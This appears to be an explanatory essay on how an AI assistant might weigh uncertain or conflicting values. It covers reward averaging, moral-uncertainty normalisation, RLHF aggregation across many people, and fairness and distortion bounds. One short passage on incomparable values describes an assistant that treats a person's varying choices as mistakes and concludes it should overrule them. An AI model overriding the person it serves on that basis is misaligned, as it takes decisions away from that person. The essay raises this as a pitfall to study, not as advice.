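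Approximating the belief can reintroduce these errors. An assistant that can't consider every hypothesis might draw 20 samples from its belief and average the reward over them. If the 1% discount rate has a probability of 0.1, there is a 12% chance that none of the samples includes it, and the assistant would then value the $1,000 at less than a tenth of a cent instead of $13.53. The approximation therefore needs to deliberately include unlikely hypotheses that have large effects on the reward.

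The repair also assumes that the belief will stay fixed. When the controller can learn, a fixed-belief policy can do worse than certainty equivalence, as it did in one of Norman's simulations. A cautious action can be best for a single period but produce too little evidence about b to improve the next period's action.

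## Why can the average ignore a value that is almost as likely as another?

An assistant can average rewards correctly over its whole belief and still do nothing for a value it considers almost as likely as the one it serves. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong describes a robot on a row of three squares that can step left, step right or stay put. One reward function pays 1 for each turn on the left square, and its rival pays 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot gives them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it hard.)

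Suppose the robot starts on the left and has 1,000 turns, with no discounting. Staying there earns 1,000 if the more likely value is correct and nothing otherwise, which averages 501. If the robot instead spends 500 turns on the left, one crossing the middle and 499 on the right, it earns 500 or 499, which averages 499.5. Staying has the higher average by only 1.5, but it leaves the less likely value with nothing instead of about half of what it could have had.

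### Would both sides agree in advance?

Armstrong argues that the robot is making no mistake. He imagines consulting an agent that cares only about the right square and doesn't yet know the probabilities. The agent knows that the robot will be unsure between two reward functions, that no square satisfies both, and that the robot will learn nothing more. It also knows that its own reward function is equally likely to be the more or less probable one. The agent would want the robot to serve the more probable function, because that gives it a 50% chance of 1,000 turns, or 500 on average, whereas splitting the time wastes a turn in the middle. It would object only after learning that its own function had a probability of 49.9%.

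This agreement supports less than it seems to because, as Armstrong notes, the same agent would be equally happy with a robot that served the less probable reward function, or one that picked at random. The reason to serve the more probable function is that, if the robot's probabilities are accurate, it will be the true one in 50.1% of cases like this, so serving it earns 501 on average.

Armstrong expects real probabilities to be less accurate than that. Learning methods tend to favour simple candidates, and human values are complex, so the ideal reward function may get too little probability. If the ideal function were rated more probable in only 20% of such cases, serving the more probable candidate would earn 200 on average, while splitting time between the candidates would still earn about 500. Armstrong considers this the hardest problem to rule out.

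The agreement also depends on treating a 50% chance of 1,000 turns as equal in value to a certain 500. Someone who prefers the certain 500 would give up one turn to get it.

### The shape of the available trade-offs

We can plot each policy as a point, with its reward under one reward function on the horizontal axis and its reward under the other on the vertical axis. A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other policy does better under one reward function without doing worse under the other. Maximising the average amounts to sliding a straight line outwards across this plot and choosing the last point it touches. The probabilities of the two reward functions set the slope of the line.

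When the frontier is flat, as the robot's nearly is, the line almost always touches it last at one end, and a tiny change in the probabilities can move the choice to the other end. With a rounded frontier, the choice moves gradually and usually partly satisfies both values. Armstrong also considers a version with two extra squares that are fairly good under both reward functions.

| Square | Reward if "left" is right | Reward if "right" is right | Average at 50.1% and 49.9% |
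|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5010 |
| Mostly left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6002 |
| Mostly right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5998 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.4990 |

Here the robot chooses the "mostly left" square, and would prefer the pure left square only if it assigned "left" a probability above 62.5%. In a harsher version, the extra squares give a reward of 1.5 under one reward function and −0.1 under the other. The robot then picks the square that gives 1.5 for "left", which has an average reward of 0.70, although that square is worse for the other value than the middle square.

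In the holiday example, a compromise worth m to either user lies beyond the straight line between plan A and plan B only if m is above 5. At m = 7, averaging selects the compromise whenever the probability of A is between 0.3 and 0.7. At m = 5.5, that range shrinks to 0.45 to 0.55, and below 5, averaging never selects it.

### Dividing one unit of a resource

An assistant often has time or money to divide. Suppose it gives a share x to value A, which has probability p, and the rest to value B, which has probability 1 − p. If the reward under each value equals that value's share, the average reward is px + (1 − p)(1 − x). This is a straight line in x, so an assistant that maximizes the average gives everything to A whenever p is above one half.

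If the reward is the square root of the share, the average is p√x + (1 − p)√(1 − x). It is highest where a little more of the resource would add the same expected reward on either side:

p / (2√x) = (1 − p) / (2√(1 − x)), which gives x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

At p = 0.6 this is 0.36/0.52, or about 69%. Other curves give other shares.

| Reward from a share x | A's share at 0.6 and 0.4 | A's share at 0.501 and 0.499 |
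|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 100% |
| x^0.9 | 98.3% | 51.0% |
| √x | 69.2% | 50.2% |
| log x | 60.0% | 50.1% |

A slight curve is enough to divide the resource almost equally between values that are almost equally likely. But when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the same curve leaves B with under 2% of it.

Diminishing returns don't guarantee B any share of the resource. B gets a share in the three curved cases because the first small amount is worth a lot for its size. If the reward is log(1 + x) instead, A gets 80% at p = 0.6 and everything once p reaches two thirds.

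Armstrong thinks diminishing returns explain much of the unease about the robot. People know that doubling the friendship in the universe would not make up for losing all the fun, but the example leaves this out. He therefore changes the rewards so that, after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). He says that with a discount factor below 1, the best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, as long as neither probability is zero. But a robot that is 99% sure of the left square would stay there as long as 0.99/(log n + 1) exceeds 0.01, which is for about 10⁴² turns.

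### A true value with less than half the weight

With more than two candidates, even the most likely value can receive none of the resources. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, points out that a candidate's weight in the average sets the rate at which the assistant trades it against the others, but doesn't reserve any share of the resources for it. If the true reward function has a weight below one half, the option with the highest average may be the worst possible one according to that function.

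For example, suppose every reward ranges from 0 to 1. The true reward function has probability 0.4, and six others have probability 0.1 each. An option that scores 1 under the true function and 0 under the rest averages 0.4. An option that scores 0 under the true function and 1 under the other six averages 0.6, so the assistant picks it.

If the true reward function has a weight w above one half, the chosen option is guaranteed a minimum score on it. The best option for the true reward function averages at least w, so the chosen option must too. If the chosen option scores t on the true reward function and at most 1 on the others, then wt + (1 − w) ≥ w, so t must be at least (2w − 1)/w. This minimum is 89% of the maximum score at w = 0.9, one third at w = 0.6 and only about 4% at w = 0.51.

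These are worst cases. Demski expects plausible candidates to agree on a lot because they all have to fit the same evidence about what people want, but that evidence is about familiar options. An assistant that searches widely for high scores may find strange options on which the candidates disagree, including some that score very high under most candidates but very low under the true one.

In the discussion under the post, Demski considers an AI that gives 50% to maximising paperclips and 50% to maximising staples. It might make a hybrid object that counts as both, but only if the hybrid is efficient enough. If paperclips and staples take the same amount of material, the hybrid must take less than twice that amount. Otherwise the AI does at least as well by making only one product and ignoring the other, so even odds don't lead it to make half of each. Another participant replied that such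 an AI would ask for clarification first. Demski answered that asking questions has downsides and evidence runs out, so the AI would eventually optimise whatever mixture remained.

Armstrong replied that Demski's one-half threshold applies only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. He argued that if losing some key ingredient causes a steep loss, the damage will probably be limited. Suppose a share x of the resource gives a reward of 1 − e^(−20x), so that a tenth of the resource gives 86% of the maximum reward. If the true value has probability 0.1 and a single rival has 0.9, an assistant that maximizes the average gives the true value 44.5% of the resource, which is enough for more than 99.9% of its maximum reward. The assistant loses almost nothing by sharing, because the rival's reward barely falls when its share drops from all of the resource to just over half.

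Armstrong acknowledged that this protection works only if the assistant's candidate reward functions include the steep loss. Demski agreed that some further assumption is necessary, but preferred one about how the candidates are learned. Demski also doubted that the true function would be among them.

Demski also mentions raising each reward to the power of its probability and multiplying the results, instead of averaging. An option worth zero under any candidate then scores zero. With linear rewards, this rule divides the resource 60–40 when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. But in the holiday example it picks the compromise over plan A even at m = 1, although plan A has a 60% chance of being worth 10. The choice also depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every reward changes nobody's preferences, but it raises plan A's score from 0 to 4.2 and the compromise's only from 1 to 2, so plan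 A wins.

### Why behaviour does not fix a common scale

These calculations all assume that the candidate rewards share a unit. In the holiday example, multiplying the rewards of the user who wants the mountains by more than 1.5 changes the choice from plan A to plan B.

Watching the user can't settle the value of k. Suppose someone who wants the mountains values a split week at 7 out of 10. That person is indifferent between the split week and a 70% chance of the mountains with nothing otherwise. If the split week is worth 14 out of 20, the person makes the same choice. Even preferences between gambles don't determine a reward function's unit or zero point. Plain rankings reveal less. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows this with a simulated robot that learns from 30 comparisons between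 options. The reward function it recovers produces the same rankings as the true one but has a different shape.

An observer can't measure the scale of a person's preferences from how consistently they choose. Some models assume that people choose more consistently when more is at stake, but a more careful person also chooses more consistently, so consistent choices could come from either strong preferences or care.

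Treating k as one more unknown doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the mountain rewards are equally likely to be on the original scale or doubled. Plan B then averages 6, the same as plan A. We can describe the same uncertainty by fixing the mountain rewards and making the sea rewards equally likely to be on the original scale or halved. Now plan A averages 4.5 and plan B averages 4, so plan A is better.

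In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) face this problem when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is correct. Two theories can agree on some comparisons without that agreement giving a consistent exchange rate between their units. Utilitarianism counts every extra year of good life equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to people who have had less. Both hold that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length, and a drug gives each patient nine more years. A 16-year-old gains √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale and 9 on the utilitarian scale, while a 64-year-old gains about 0.54 and 9. Equating the two gains makes one prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units for the younger patient and about 17 for the older.

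MacAskill and his co-authors still think that some theories are comparable. They say "utilitarianism" covers many theories with the same structure but different stakes, and we have to judge which is most plausible. An assistant would therefore have to set the scale using judgments about how much things matter, as well as data about choices.

### Range and variance

When no comparison between theories is available, one can impose a common scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which treats each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example with two equally likely theories and three options.

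| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Theory 2 after rescaling | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

Before rescaling, option C wins because the numbers in Theory 2 happen to be bigger. After rescaling, option B wins easily and is nearly the best option under both theories.

But range normalisation gives too much influence to theories that sort all options into two groups. In another of the book's examples, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. If she normalises by range over all possible options, lying counts as being as bad as that outcome. She then shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence that lying is absolutely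 wrong were only 0.000001%.

MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to give every theory the same variance by dividing its values by their standard deviation across the options. They argue that this gives incomparable theories "equal say", meaning that influence depends only on how likely each theory is. Suppose one theory scores five options at 0 and five at 1, while another scores one at 0, eight at 0.5 and one at 1. Their ranges are equal, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22. After the division, the gap between the best and worst options is 2 for the first theory and about 4.5 for the second.

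Listing one option as two identical options changes the variance, so variance normalisation also needs a rule for weighting options. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that both variance normalisation and following the most credible theory can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation by the standards of every theory the person takes seriously.

### When one candidate has very high stakes

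Without normalisation, an unlikely candidate can dominate the average. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Doug, who could tell a lie to save ten lives. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, which puts the net value of lying at 9.99. He gives the remaining 1% to a theory on which lying is infinitely bad, so the average value of lying is minus infinity. Any probability above zero would give the same result. Doug should also give some probability to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely bad. Both choices then have an average of minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them.

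The book replies that uncertainty about facts, such as a small chance of an infinitely good afterlife, raises the same difficulty, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. It also suggests interpreting absolutist theories as rankings that don't specify how much worse one option is than another.

Large finite stakes are enough to cause trouble. Suppose the holiday assistant assigns a probability of 0.001 to the user valuing staying at home at 10,000 and any trip at nothing. Staying at home then averages 10, more than either trip. Armstrong describes a related effect, in which an assistant puts its effort into whichever candidates are easiest to satisfy. If an hour of work is worth 10 under an easy candidate and 1 under the ideal one, the assistant will spend time on the ideal one only if its probability is above 10/11.

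Armstrong's remedy is to normalise all the reward functions, though he says every standard method introduces some distortion. In the holiday example, giving every candidate a range of 10 reduces the average for staying at home to 0.01. But if the user has a serious medical reason not to travel, the high stakes are real, and normalising them away would be a dangerous mistake. The case for equal say therefore applies only to values that have no true common scale.

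### Experiments with the trolley problem

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested several of these rules on agents trained in small grid worlds. In the basic world, a trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it to hit one bystander instead. The utilitarian reward is −1 for diverting and −X for doing nothing. The deontological reward, which counts only harm the agent causes, is −1 for diverting and 0 for doing nothing. The probabilities of the two theories are fixed, so the agent never learns which is correct.

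They first maximised the probability-weighted sum, then repeated the test with the deontological rewards multiplied by ten. This change of scale leaves the deontological preferences the same but greatly changes what the agent does. With five people on the track, diverting the trolley has the higher weighted sum when the probability of utilitarianism is above 20% on the original scale, but that threshold rises to 71% on the enlarged one. Variance normalisation gave the same results on both scales.

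They also tried a voting system. For each theory they trained a separate agent with a fixed budget of votes, and scaled its votes by the theory's probability. This removes the problem of scale, but when there was only one decision to make, the more probable theory won however many people were at risk. The system also failed to compromise in a version where the agent could push a man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

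| Choice | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Apart from minor training artefacts, the voting system never selected diverting the trolley, because neither theory ranks that option first. Variance normalisation selected it when the two theories had similar probabilities.

Variance normalisation failed a different test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option, with a reward of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose it, but adding it shifted many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. A calculation for a single decision with X = 5 shows why. With two options, the gap between them is two standard deviations under either theory, so the agent diverts the trolley when utilitarianism has a probability above 50%. The doomsday option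 raises the utilitarian standard deviation from 2 to 140, but the deontological one only from 0.5 to 4.5. Measured in standard deviations, the utilitarian gap shrinks much more, so the agent now diverts the trolley only when utilitarianism has a probability above about 89%.

The experiments used hand-written rewards and one training run per variant, so they illustrate how the rules behave but are weak evidence of how often the failures would occur in realistic tasks. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that no rule can avoid all of these failures, because of impossibility results about voting.

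### Values with no common measure

Normalisation supplies a common scale when none is known, but some philosophers hold that certain values have no common scale. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies to AI Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, even within one person's outlook. If he was right, no correct weights exist and the mean reward is undefined. The paper describes the usual technical response, which is to keep every option on the Pareto frontier and accept that some pairs are incomparable. This avoids arbitrary weights, but the assistant still has to choose among the remaining options, which in the holiday example include both plans and any compromise worth more than zero.

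Benavoli and colleagues model such a person as having several reward functions. The person definitely prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them. They point out that the comparisons used to train language models usually force people to pick a winner. In their model, a person who has to choose between incomparable options weights the reward functions slightly differently each time, around some average. The person may therefore choose differently on different days, which looks like error to an observer.

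The apparent error is largest where the values conflict. Suppose the weight on the first value averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An option that is better by 0.5 on both values always wins. An option that is better by 3 on the first value and worse by 2 on the second has the same average advantage but wins only about 84% of the time. An assistant that treats the 16% of cases where it loses as mistakes may conclude that it should overrule the person. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a rational person may answer "incomparable", none of the assistant's alternatives is better under every reward function than letting that person decide, though this doesn't prove that letting the person decide is best. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) develops a learning method that accepts such answers and connects them to rewards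 with several dimensions.

An assistant can sometimes act well without an exact scale. *Moral Uncertainty* suggests filling in the missing comparisons in every way that fits the person's existing preferences, and ranking one option above another if it has the higher average every time. This works when values are only partly incomparable. Someone may be unable to rank a career as an excellent clarinettist against one as an excellent philosopher, but still prefer being an outstanding clarinettist to being a mediocre philosopher. If a theory allows no trade-offs, almost any numbers fit it, and the rule gives almost no guidance. The book shows that a 0.01% chance that such a theory is right could prevent the rule from ranking saving a hundred lives above curing a different person's headache. The book avoids this by also normalising for variance.

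If the mountain rewards in the holiday example are multiplied by an unknown k, and a compromise is worth 7 out of 10 to either user, then plan A averages 6, plan B averages 4k and the compromise averages 4.2 + 2.8k. The compromise is best for every k between about 0.64 and 3.5. An assistant that doesn't know exactly how the two values compare, but is confident that k is in that range, can choose the compromise. If the values have no common scale, k can be any positive number, and each of the three plans is best for some k.

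## What changes when the conflicting values belong to different people?

Suppose ten people book a holiday together, and six want the sea while four want the mountains. If they all have to take the same trip, each plan has the same average as it did for a single user who wanted the sea with probability 0.6. Asking the single user could resolve the assistant's uncertainty about what they want, but the assistant already knows how the ten people are split, and asking them wouldn't settle their disagreement.

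If people can take different trips, the answers become useful because the assistant can send each person where they want to go, for an average of 10. A system that stores only the proportions, 60% and 40%, can't do this because it has no record of who wants what.

### One reward model for many people

Many chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which stores little more than the proportions. They ask people to choose between two responses at a time, fit a reward model that scores every response, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual model, Bradley-Terry, assumes that a person prefers response X to response Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is X's score minus Y's. If X wins 60% of its comparisons with Y, the best fit for d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fit is the same whether one wavering person picks X 60% of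 the time or 60% of people always pick X.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer X by 1 point and 40% prefer Y by 10. If each person's less preferred option is worth 0, the mean utility is 0.6 for X and 4 for Y. But if people always pick their favourite, X wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

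Inconsistent choices can correct the error. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities as the scores, someone who prefers X by 1 picks it 73% of the time, while someone who prefers Y by 10 almost always picks Y. X then wins 44% of the comparisons, so Y gets the higher score. X gets the higher score again once the majority who prefer it pick it more than five times in six. The noise in people's choices therefore carries information about how much they care, if the people who choose more consistently do care more.

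### Borda count

With more than two options, the result also depends on which other options are listed. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes the data cover all pairs equally. Suppose the 60% rank a third option last (X, Y, Z), and the 40% rank it second (Y, Z, X).

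| Option | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now has the highest score, although X still beats it by 60 to 40 and nobody has changed their mind.

An option's Borda count is also the average of its percentiles in people's own rankings. A person who prefers Y to X by 10 points therefore has no more influence than one who prefers it by 1, unless other options fall between the two. Ranking by Borda count matches ranking by mean utility if people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, as when the only hidden factor is random error. No method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons in which people only pick the option they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that underweighting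 extreme preferences is not always bad, because catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread reveals disagreement. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture.

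They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases. Another version of the new method did so in 32.1% of cases, but in only 13.4% when it ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their score distributions, so the improvement came from using the distribution cautiously. This version was slightly worse than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of 66.2% against 68.2%. The method treats the scores of two responses as independent, so it can show that people disagree about a response, but not whether the people who like it are the ones who dislike another.

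### How far below the best average?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the single reward model as fitting a "mythical user" to the choices of many real ones. They measure how much average utility a training method can lose. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method could achieve as little as half the best possible average utility.

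Utilities range from 0 to 1, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with utility differences multiplied by β, so a higher β means more consistent choices. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), however many people take part. Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this bound. It seeks a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. For RLHF, the best guarantee Gölz and colleagues prove is the square of this bound.

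| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true figure for RLHF is between this upper bound and a lower bound that approaches β as β grows. At high β, the true figure is therefore at least about twice the minimum.

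The lower limit for all methods comes from a population whose comparisons contain no information. In one such population, 19.9% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β = 5, every response wins half its comparisons with every other, so no method can tell which one is special, even though its average utility is 0.199 and that of each other response is 0.080.

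Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour, and under this limit the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In a version of the construction by Gölz and colleagues with β = 10, nearly everyone values responses a, b and c at 0.1, 0 and 1, while one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and the others at 0. The original chatbot almost never gives c, and the limit prevents training from making it common, so training effectively chooses between a and b. The average utility is about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b. But if nearly all the comparisons are with c, b wins 0.025% of them and a wins 0.022%. The reward model then scores b higher, and the trained chatbot favours b, even though its average utility is 500 times lower. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under any such limit.

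### Fairer rules and separate policies

These bounds assume that the goal is the highest average, which some researchers reject because maximizing the average can leave a group with nothing. In the example with X and Y, a chatbot can also choose at random, so the rules differ in how often they select X.

| Rule | Chance of X | Each person in the 60% gets | Each person in the 40% gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
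| Majority choice | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Proportional to first choices | 60% | 0.6 | 4 | 1.96 |
| Highest mean utility | 0% | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Each person's own favourite | Varies by person | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a chatbot to serve the worst-off group. Their algorithm assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then repeatedly updates the chatbot to improve its score for the group currently doing worst. They also prove that a single reward model must fit a group badly if the group's preferences are distinctive, and that the minimum error grows as the group's share of the data shrinks.

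When one group of simulated users outnumbered another ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices with 71.6% accuracy but the minority's with only 42.0%, which is worse than chance. In another test, responses from the proposed alternative beat the original chatbot's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's, while a chatbot trained with a single reward model on ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. But the alternative was trained on evenly balanced groups, and with the same balance the single reward model reached 56.0% and 52.0%, so the fair comparison shows a smaller gain. Another limitation is that GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the responses.

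The worst-off rule ignores group size. In the table, it picks X 91% of the time because the majority can gain so little from any option. It would do the same if that group were 1% of the population, even though the other 99% would lose nine tenths of what they could have had.

A chatbot can avoid much of the conflict by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns one policy for many overlapping groups from a single comparison per user. For every group at once, the method approaches the best distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved possible for a whole population. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the chatbot is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

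The researchers tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings as utilities and grouping people by characteristics such as age and expertise. In the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08 for their method and 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving coffees at random scored 1.12, which was better than Nash learning. The two methods that learned one policy for everyone raised the overall average but left several groups worse off than random service did. With synthetic ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue, distortion was 1.07 for their method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so they had some idea of which characteristics mattered. If users' groups are unrelated to their preferences, no method that relies on those groups can beat the general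 limit.

A single policy shared by everyone can still reflect the size of each group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that both RLHF and Nash learning switch from always choosing X to always choosing Y when the share of people who prefer X falls from 50.1% to 49.9%. Kim and colleagues would ideally give each option a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares exactly, but they set upper limits. If 40% of people prefer Y to X, at most 40% can rank Y first. Kim and colleagues therefore set each option's probability in proportion to its lowest share of wins against any rival. In this case, X gets 60% and Y gets 40%. In the three-option example, Z gets nothing.

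In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choices beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional rule. But under the proportional rule, every film's probability was at least 49% of its share of first choices, while RLHF and Nash learning gave some people's favourites no chance. The same conflict appeared when a language model was trained to name favourite colours. It was weaker on more realistic prompts, partly because another model had to estimate which group each response served.

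Proportional choice makes sense for a group but not for uncertainty about one person. If a single user wants the sea with probability 0.6, an assistant that books the sea 60% of the time earns 5.2 on average, while one that always books it earns 6. Using the same 60% lottery for the ten holidaymakers lowers their average by the same amount, but it gives the four who want the mountains a chance of going there.

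### Harsanyi's case for the average

The best argument for averaging across people is a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). If each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

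Because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, the value of a prospect to the group can depend only on the members' expected utilities. The axioms require the value of a coin toss between two prospects to be halfway between their values, and similarly for other odds. Each member's expected utilities combine in the same way. Only a linear function satisfies this for every possible gamble, so the group's value must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant.

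The worst-off rule therefore breaks one of the assumptions. On the holiday, plan A and plan B both give the worst-off people 0, but a coin toss between them gives everyone an expected 5. The rule ranks the toss above either plan, whereas expected utility requires all three to be equally good. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer will reject the assumption that the group's preferences must satisfy the axioms, while someone who accepts the axioms has to say that the toss has no value of its own, since some people get nothing however it lands.

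The theorem doesn't set the weights or a common scale for different people's utilities. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the group. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains that he thought uneven weights would be irrational for this observer, because equal weights maximise expected utility. The argument treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about which person the observer will be. An observer with a 60% chance of wanting the sea is in the same position as the assistant with one uncertain user. But the four who want the mountains already know their preference, so they may object, as Armstrong's agent would after learning the probabilities.

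### When some people are more patient than others

Averaging can also make a group reverse its decisions. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe two people who share everything they consume. One has a discount factor of 0.5 per day and the other 0.8. Receiving 10 units today is worth 20 to them in total, while 15 tomorrow is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards arrive a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. The next day, they face the original choice and take the 10 after all.

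Neither person would change their mind in this way. The reversal happens because the impatient person's interest in later rewards fades faster, so the patient person has more influence over distant choices. The same effect made Weitzman's average discount rate fall over time. With one user whose patience is unknown, the assistant can learn the true discount factor and then plan consistently, but with two people there is no single true factor to learn because each person has their own.

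Jackson and Yariv prove that if people's discount factors differ at all, any group utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either be inconsistent over time or follow one member's preferences alone. The problem therefore isn't limited to adding up utilities. Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which people chose payments on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the choosers were inconsistent over time in a way that favoured the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

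Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem assumes the group judges its future in the same way on every date. Without that assumption, the group can be consistent if each person's weight is multiplied by their own discount factor each day and the weights are then rescaled to total 100%. In the example, equal weights on the first day become 38% for the impatient person and 62% for the patient one on the second. Waiting for the 15 is then worth 10.27, compared with 10 for not waiting, so the group keeps to its plan. But after ten days the impatient person's weight is below 1%.

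Whether that is unfair depends on how one thinks about the past. Millner and Heal imagine twin sisters who share an inheritance equally. Ten years later, the impatient twin has spent much more of her half. A planner who again gave them equal weight would have a reason to take money from the patient twin, whereas a planner with shifting weights would keep the original division.

### Reasons to misstate one's preferences

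In an assistance game with one human, the human gains by teaching the robot accurately, but when there are several humans, each can gain by exaggerating. In the example with X and Y, noisy but honest answers gave Y 56% of the wins. If the majority instead picked X every time, X would get 60% of the wins. In the three-option example, the majority could claim to like Z better than Y, which would cut Y's Borda count from 70% to 40% and let X win.

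In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and then maximises a combination of their rewards. They apply Gibbard's theorem to the case where the robot's later actions matter much more to people than the demonstrations do. In that case, if the robot's rule involves no chance and gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the rule must either limit the robot to two possible courses of action or let one person decide. In their simulated grid world, a person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person had similar tastes, but did better with a misleading demonstration when their tastes were opposed.

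How much a group can gain by misreporting its rankings depends on the rule. When Kim and colleagues tested this with films, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning and 0.0009 under a version of their own rule tilted slightly towards the majority.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest discouraging dishonesty by making people live with the results of their choices. In their second model, people take turns operating the system, and then the robot picks the option that most people chose most often. Suppose nobody values any option above 1, and everyone's favourite beats their next choice by more than 0.1. If each person has more than 20 turns, they can't gain by misleading the robot, because they would lose more from 20 turns with a worse option than they could gain from the robot's decision. But the robot in this model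 acts only once after everyone's turns. If it acted a thousand times, people would need about a thousand times as many turns for the same guarantee.

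## How does acting on the best estimate stop learning, and what does dual control do instead?

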